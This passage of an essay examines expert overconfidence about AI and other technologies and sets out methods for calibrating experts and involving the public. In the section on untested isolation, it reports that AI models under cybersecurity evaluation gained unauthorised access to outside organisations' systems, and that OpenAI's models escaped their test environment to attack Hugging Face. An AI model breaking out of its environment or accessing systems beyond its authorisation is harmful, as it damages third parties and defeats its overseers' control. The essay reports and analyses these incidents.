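More recent research describes the same problem. In *No One to Blame* (2026), a machine-learning engineer gives the excuse "I am just using someone else's component." A team leader says it is hard to tell whether an algorithm learned a behaviour by itself or the organisation intervened. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to trace a failure and each participant can plausibly blame another.

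*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that finally uses an AI system may not know its risks. A supplier may know of a risk but keep quiet, probably for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may also create a risk without realising it. Or the risk may come from combining several suppliers' technologies and appear only when somebody uses the finished system. If every supplier told its customers everything it knew, that would help with the first problem but leave the other two.

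These accounts explain how an organisation can miss a risk, and what they describe resembles the structural secrecy and the problem of many hands at NASA. But interviews about responsibility don't show how often such gaps lead to harm, or how sure anyone was that the system was safe. A documented failure provides better evidence of how sure people were.

### The tests that nobody had isolated

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed such a failure in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests of hacking skills. The tests ran in or alongside environments provided by a contractor, Irregular. Both companies wrongly believed that these environments had no internet connection, and Anthropic had told the models this in their instructions.

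Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies, but doesn't say which of them was supposed to make sure the environments were isolated. It says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem. Both companies could also have examined the records more thoroughly afterwards.

The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic began looking for them only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to unauthorised access. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

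Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the six bad runs because they were so rare. Someone reading 1,000 randomly chosen records would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one. Checking the connection before the tests began would have been far more effective, but both companies believed they already knew what the check would show.

Two organisations can be less careful together than one would be alone. Suppose a company that knows it is solely responsible checks the connection 95% of the time, and so misses 5% of faults. If two companies share the job and each half expects the other to do it, each might check only 70% of the time, and both would fail to check 9% of the time. Anthropic's account doesn't show whether this happened, but the company says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

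This is the clearest AI example of divided work making people overconfident. But it comes from Anthropic's account of its own failure, and the company has an interest in presenting the incidents as operational mistakes instead of signs that its models are dangerous. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, and Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR. As with the Challenger disaster, we can't tell from a known failure how often such beliefs are right.

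Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that incidents similar to OpenAI's, but less severe, have happened across the industry. They may not all have the same cause. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open, and a misunderstanding with a contractor explains that failure but not OpenAI's.

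Outsiders also played a part in the OpenAI case, though a different one. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests.

### Employees who want the option to slow down

AI companies' staff do not seem to be generally complacent, since employees of several leading companies have publicly asked for a way to slow their own work. In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, they warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able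 to Pace*.

A copy of the list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, so seniority didn't stop them from worrying. But the list leaves out employees who declined to sign, so it can't show how concern varies with rank.

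The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now, and its signatories disagree about how urgent the problem is. In the comments on akrolsmir's copy, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that companies must coordinate to slow down "to survive". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet but wants the option to slow down. Others worry that controls on AI could be excessive or concentrate power. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording, so the statement was not purely a protest by employees against their managers.

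Amodei went further in his September essay, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of AI agents might do. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

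The essay is evidence against the stereotype that experts can't change their minds. Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from models that weak. But a worried expert can still be overconfident. Amodei also writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet. He gives no probability for either forecast, so nobody can score them properly.

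Other specialists disagree with Amodei about how much time researchers need. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make AI's risks very small and that pausing its development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible. Both take the danger seriously, but at least one of them is badly wrong about how hard it is to remove.

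### Executives and the public

An expert can fear AI without understanding what other people fear about it. An engineer who worries about human extinction, for example, might not know why a town objects to a data centre. The employees' statement is about AI that builds better AI, while Mint's *The American rebellion against AI is gaining steam*, from May 2026, reports that Americans were angry about energy prices, job losses, and harm to education and children's mental health.

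The two groups agree more about speed. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, as Bull (2026) reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The signatories, who want the ability to slow it down, share this concern with much of the public, though their reasons may differ.

An earlier letter also suggests that many employees think about how their work affects society. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. The dispute concerned mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons.

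There is better evidence of detachment among executives. Futurism quotes an Axios report that executives at several leading AI companies were surprised by negative public opinion. Pew had found in 2023 that about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, so the executives shouldn't have been surprised. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a recent Pew survey in which 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

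Futurism's other examples are less clear. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the backlash "extremely hurtful" and blamed "doomers" for spreading a negative story about AI. His complaint resembles the deficit model but doesn't show that he was surprised. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman complained about cynics who find AI underwhelming, but that is a disagreement about what AI can do, not about its dangers. Altman said in February that the public's embrace of AI felt "surprisingly slow", but he may have meant how quickly people are adopting it.

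Altman's case shows why detachment and complacency need separate tests. Five months after that remark, he told reporters he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. He described the Hugging Face attack as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. The attack seems to have made him more worried about AI, but we can't tell from that whether he understood the public any better.

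Company founders also differ sharply from the public on how fast AI should advance. In a poll reported by Mint, 77% of technology founders wanted America to accelerate AI innovation as quickly as possible, compared with about 30% of Democrats and half of Republicans. Enthusiasm among people who promote a technology fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, but the poll asked what people wanted, so it doesn't show whether founders were too sure that AI was safe.

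### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Competition may lead a company to take risks that its own staff think unwise, because it expects its rivals to take them anyway. Suppose two companies each gain 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each company gets one more point by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and end up with 1 point each instead of 3, even though neither has misjudged a risk.

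The employees' statement describes a similar trap, in which each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. An overconfident developer who thinks the danger is small has little reason to want limits on the whole industry, while one who feels trapped by competition should welcome them. The statement and Amodei's essay therefore fit the competition explanation better, at least for the people who signed or wrote them.

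However, asking for an agreement that governments may never reach requires very little sacrifice. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of what its leaders believe. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack even though its rivals could have kept going, which suggests that its concern was real and that competition doesn't remove all choice. Competition may also encourage overconfidence, as it did among the advisers selling their guesses in Radzevick and Moore's experiments.

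**Commercial interest.** Companies have a reason to play down risks that might frighten customers or lead to regulation. In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much, which would fit this motive. But companies may also gain by stressing danger, because a frightening product sounds powerful and strict rules can keep out smaller competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing for the sale.

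If commercial interest can explain both reassurance and alarm, we can't test that explanation with public statements alone. Comparing what a company's staff say publicly with what they write in internal risk assessments would help. If the internal estimates were much higher or lower than the public ones, the problem would be dishonesty rather than overconfidence.

**Secrecy.** Outsiders rarely see such internal documents, so some of the gap between AI developers and the public could come from a difference in information. For example, OpenAI's most capable model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. The public couldn't have had an informed opinion about a system it didn't know existed. Secrecy also makes mistakes inside a company harder to catch, because fewer people can notice them. It is therefore partly an alternative to the claim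 about divided work and partly an example of it.

**Self-selection.** Some people choose which AI company to work for based on safety. Amodei says in his November essay that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. That may help explain why Anthropic employees made up 47% of the first-day signatories, even though Google and Meta are far larger. They may also have found it easier to sign because their chief executive had. About a quarter of all signatories stayed anonymous, which suggests that some saw a risk in giving their names.

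Self-selection can create apparent evidence both for and against the claim that experts are overconfident. If people who fear AI refuse to build it, those who remain will seem complacent even if the job changed nobody's mind. If they instead join companies to make it safer, their letters will make the industry look more worried than most of its staff are. The 1,134 names show that a substantial group of insiders shares some of the public's alarm, but don't reliably indicate how many of their colleagues do.

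## What makes expert risk judgement more accurate and more open to public concern?

Making experts' estimates more accurate and making experts listen to the public are separate tasks, and a method that achieves one may not achieve the other. An American nuclear test in 1954 failed at both. Waldman (2026), in *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, recounts that a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific exploded with twice the power any of its scientists had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was outside the announced danger zone with 23 men aboard.

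Physicists with better calibrated estimates might have prevented this, because a wider range for the bomb's power would have justified a larger danger zone. Consulting fishermen would not have improved the calculation. But American officials then failed to take warnings from Japan seriously, and better physics would not have changed that. Their doctors said the crew would recover within a month, but Japanese doctors doubted this, and one of the crew died that September. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission said the radioactivity would soon fade, although radioactive fish had already turned up at the Osaka market.

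### Testing experts before trusting them

Experts' standing among their colleagues is a poor guide to their accuracy, as Burgman and colleagues found. An alternative dates from the late 1980s, when the mathematician Roger Cooke began to develop a way to weight experts by their results on a test, which he called the classical model. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, volcanoes and food-borne disease. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the steps:

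1. The analyst writes test questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst knows them or will soon learn them.
2. For every question, each expert gives three numbers. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
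3. The analyst counts how many true answers fell into each of an expert's bins. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, get counts at least as far from the expected ones. It runs from 0 to 1.
4. Her information score measures how narrowly she concentrated her probability. Without it, an expert could do well by giving enormous ranges.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, but gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off.
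6. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probabilities on the real questions, whose answers nobody knows.

The two scores come from these formulas:

distance from perfect calibration = 2 × sum over bins of [count × ln(count ÷ expected count)]

information = sum over bins of [probability × ln(probability ÷ share of the scale that the bin covers)]

The analyst converts the distance into a probability with a chi-squared table (three degrees of freedom) and averages the information over all the questions.

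Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and divide each scale into four bins. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, the expected numbers of correct answers falling in the four bins are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The cautious expert's bins cover 20, 30, 30 and 20 points of the scale, while the confident expert's cover 40, 10, 10 and 40.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
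|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Width of 90% range | 60 points | 20 points |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.007 |
| Weight | 97% | 3% |

The confident expert's ranges were a third as wide as the cautious expert's, but 8 of the 20 correct answers fell outside them. If the confident expert gives a storage tank a 2% chance of leaking this year and the cautious expert gives it 20%, the simple average is 11%, while the average using Cooke's weights is about 19%.

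A few answers can change the weights substantially. If the confident expert had missed six answers instead of eight, with three on each side, her calibration score would have been 0.10, her weight 35%, and the combined estimate for the tank about 14%. Calibration largely determines the weights because calibration scores often differ between experts by factors of thousands, while information scores differ much less.

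### Is weighting better than a simple average?

Experts need some kind of correction. In 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2015, fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert elicitation*). But giving every expert the same weight is also a correction, and it requires no test questions.

In early comparisons, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) faults these comparisons for judging the winner by Cooke's own formula and for using the same questions that had set the weights. An expert who was lucky on those questions would get a high weight and then appear to deserve it.

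The decision analyst Robert Clemen reported a fairer test in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights without it, and checked how well the weighted experts predicted the missing answer. Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least that favourable about 21% of the time.

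Cooke objected that removing one question tilts the weights towards the experts who got it wrong. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) illustrates this with a coin. One expert says it has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. If one tail is removed from the record, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance.

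In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke split the questions in each of 13 studies into halves, set performance weights with each half and tested them on the other. The performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Colson and Cooke then set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, and performance weights won in 26 of 33 studies. With more data, the count rose to 42 of 49 in Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. These results are hard to attribute to luck, but Cooke invented the method and wrote or co-wrote all three papers, which still use his formula to decide which weights won.

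Performance weights did better than equal weights because they produced narrower ranges, not because they improved calibration. On questions that were not used to set the weights, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. But performance weighting gave about twice as much information, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. A regulator who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence can therefore get most of the benefit from a simple average, while one who needs a narrower range has a reason to add the test questions that performance weighting requires.

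A regulator combining experts' estimates has to average their probabilities rather than the ends of their ranges. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which is outside both experts' ranges. Averaging their probabilities spreads the answer between 0 and 11, which keeps their disagreement visible. Cooke and his colleagues describe a study in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' best guesses was 533, but the median of their combined probabilities was close to 200, whether or not better-performing experts were given more weight.

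Tests of experts' calibration can mislead when the questions are related. If an analyst asks about the same disease in ten regions, one unexpected epidemic could make a well-calibrated expert wrong ten times. Calleo (2026) simulated this problem in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. A threshold that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. Calleo also estimates that, in three real studies, 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. Adding more questions of the same kind therefore has limited value.

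### Training and discussion

Forecasters can also learn to make better estimates. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, used a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies to test a course on avoiding errors of judgement. The course took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with a control group.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a 75% chance on an event that then happens. Her score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A forecast of about 76% would have improved that score by 10%. The benefit of training is small for any one forecast, but an hour of training is worthwhile because the gain applies to hundreds of them.

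In the same series of tournaments, Mellers et al. found that training, working in teams, and grouping the best forecasters together all improved calibration. They also improved resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. These forecasters answered questions about world politics and soon learned the outcomes. A safety analyst who estimates the chance of a meltdown can take the same training, but she won't get such quick feedback on her estimates.

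Talking to colleagues can expose mistakes, but it can also lead everyone to follow the most senior or confident person. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is meant to expose mistakes while avoiding this deference. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) describes how participants study a question, make a first estimate and discuss their reasons. Each participant then makes a second estimate, privately and anonymously, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

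The second estimates do seem to be better. In one study, 76 people with varying expertise predicted 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and Victoria Hemming's slides *The IDEA protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* report that the estimates improved after discussion. Discussion may also lead people to share errors, but *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* found that forecasts of world events lost relatively little independence and that greater group accuracy made up for this loss.

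None of these methods requires an expert to learn what the public cares about. A panel could accurately estimate how many people a chemical will poison but not address what people living near the factory wanted to know, such as who would pay to clean up the river.

### Technologies of humility

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in politics, argues in *Technologies of Humility* (2003) that better prediction is not enough. She calls methods such as risk assessment and cost–benefit analysis "technologies of hubris" and criticises them on three grounds. They focus on known dangers, so people who use them become too confident that the picture is complete. They make value judgements look like technical findings, which keeps the public from debating them. And they leave little room to challenge their own assumptions.

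Her example of the last problem is chemical testing. Toxicologists have greatly refined their methods, but they have often tested one chemical at a time, while people are exposed to many at once. An expert could give perfectly calibrated answers about each of 50 chemicals and still know little about their combined effects.

Jasanoff wants governments to add "technologies of humility", by which she means regular ways of examining what nobody can predict or control. She proposes four subjects for discussion:

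- **Framing.** What is the purpose, and has the government asked the right question? A policy on single chemicals can't find a danger that comes from a mixture.
- **Vulnerability.** Who will be hurt? Analysts sort people into groups such as children or the "maximally exposed", but a person's history, home and social ties also affect how well she can cope.
- **Distribution.** Who benefits, and who pays? In the late 1990s, activists campaigned against seeds designed to produce sterile crops, because poor farmers would have had to buy new seed every year. Monsanto, which was reported to be acquiring the technology, backed down.
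- **Learning.** How can we know what went wrong? After a gas leak from a chemical plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry improved its accounting and communication. It did not develop ways to assess the danger of moving a technology to a very different country.

These questions directly address the gap between experts and public concern, and the first may also improve accuracy by revealing a danger the experts left out. But a group can discuss all four and still state its probabilities too precisely. Jasanoff gives examples but does not compare decisions made with and without such discussions, and she acknowledges that her four subjects have "untested force".

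### Conferences and assemblies

Governments have tried consensus conferences, among other methods, to bring the public into technical decisions. In these conferences, which Denmark made popular in the 1980s, a small group of lay people studies a technology, questions experts in public and writes a report. The group chooses many of the questions, so experts have to respond to concerns they might not have raised.

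A citizens' assembly is larger, often with around 100 members. Organisers choose them by lot and adjust the selection so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and other respects. Members hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations. An assembly's views may differ from those in an opinion poll because its members have had time to learn and change their minds.

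Some citizens' assemblies have influenced major decisions. Ireland's, made up of 99 citizens and a judge as chair, recommended in 2017 that the country end its constitutional ban on abortion. The government held a referendum the next year, and about two thirds of voters agreed. But abortion is mainly a question of values, so the Irish case doesn't show that an assembly can judge a technical risk well.

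Timing can limit what a public panel on AI achieves. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly chosen residents of Belgium met over three weekends to discuss AI and make recommendations. European negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023. The panel could still advise governments on later policy, but it came too late to shape the law's basic design.

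Jasanoff notes that many participants lack the knowledge or money to use formal procedures, and that a one-off conference may have no lasting influence. She wants citizens involved at the start of research and development, when a company can still change a product cheaply. At that stage, however, people have to judge something that doesn't exist yet, and researchers may not know what it will do.

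### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies could let outsiders check their work without holding a public assembly. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as its employees. This mainly helps with accuracy. For example, an evaluator with that access might have tested the internet connection that Anthropic and its contractor both believed was closed. Evaluators would bring the company closer to public concerns only if they had a reason to look into them and could report what they found.

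Access doesn't guarantee independence. In Murrie and colleagues' experiment, forensic experts gave different risk scores for the same offenders depending on which side they thought had hired them. An evaluator who depends on a company for her pay, data or next invitation may similarly favour that company. Independent funding, a fixed term and a right to publish would reduce this bias.

Independent evaluators may share the staff's blind spots if they come from the same profession. Waldman argues that a technology used in society raises many kinds of problems and engineers understand only some of them. He is writing about who advises governments, but the argument also applies to evaluators.

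Suppose an AI system has 100 faults, of which 70 are technical and 30 concern how people will use it. The company's engineers find 80% of the technical faults and 20% of the others. A second team can then look for the remaining 38.

| Second team | Finds, of technical faults | Finds, of faults in use | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers with the same skills | 80% | 20% | 22 |
| People who know how customers use the system | 20% | 80% | 16 |

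The second kind of team would find only 38 faults on its own, compared with the engineers' 62, but it is the better addition because it finds faults the engineers miss. The engineers might still be the better choice if one of the remaining technical faults could let an AI system escape its test environment. So the choice of evaluators depends on which faults would do the most harm, and people outside the profession may have useful views on that.

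Evaluators can be overconfident too, and their forecasts are easy to check. Before each test, the evaluators and the company's engineers could write down how often they expect a model to break a rule, with a 90% range. After 50 tests, comparing these ranges with the results would show whether either group routinely makes its ranges too narrow, though it would provide little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

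### When participation goes wrong

Powerful groups can use openness for their own purposes. Jasanoff describes a law that the US Congress passed in 1998 to give the public access to data from publicly funded research. Its sponsor, Senator Richard Shelby, wanted Harvard researchers to release the data from an air pollution study that had helped justify strict new limits. Anyone could then challenge the researchers' interpretation, including people whose real objection was to the limits. Such challenges may uncover genuine errors, but wealthy groups can afford to bring more of them.

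Officials can also consult people and then ignore them. Jasanoff says governments often use ethics committees to reassure the public at the end of a process, when little can change. A government could make recommendations harder to ignore by promising in advance to answer each one by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejects, though it could still reject them all.

Another objection is that public concern can send money and attention to the wrong dangers. The lay people Slovic and colleagues surveyed, for example, wrongly thought homicide killed as many people as stroke. Waldman wants governments to respond to deep uncertainty about technology with "abundant precaution", but a rule that delays a dangerous product may also delay a useful medicine.

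Suppose a city has $10 million to spend, and preventing a death from stroke costs $100,000 while preventing a homicide costs $500,000. Spending it all on strokes would save 100 lives. If residents persuade the city to move half the money to homicides, it will save 60. They may have a good reason, since a murder is a wrong that the city has a duty to prevent. But if they asked for the change because they thought the two causes killed equally many people, they might choose differently once they knew it would save 40 fewer lives.
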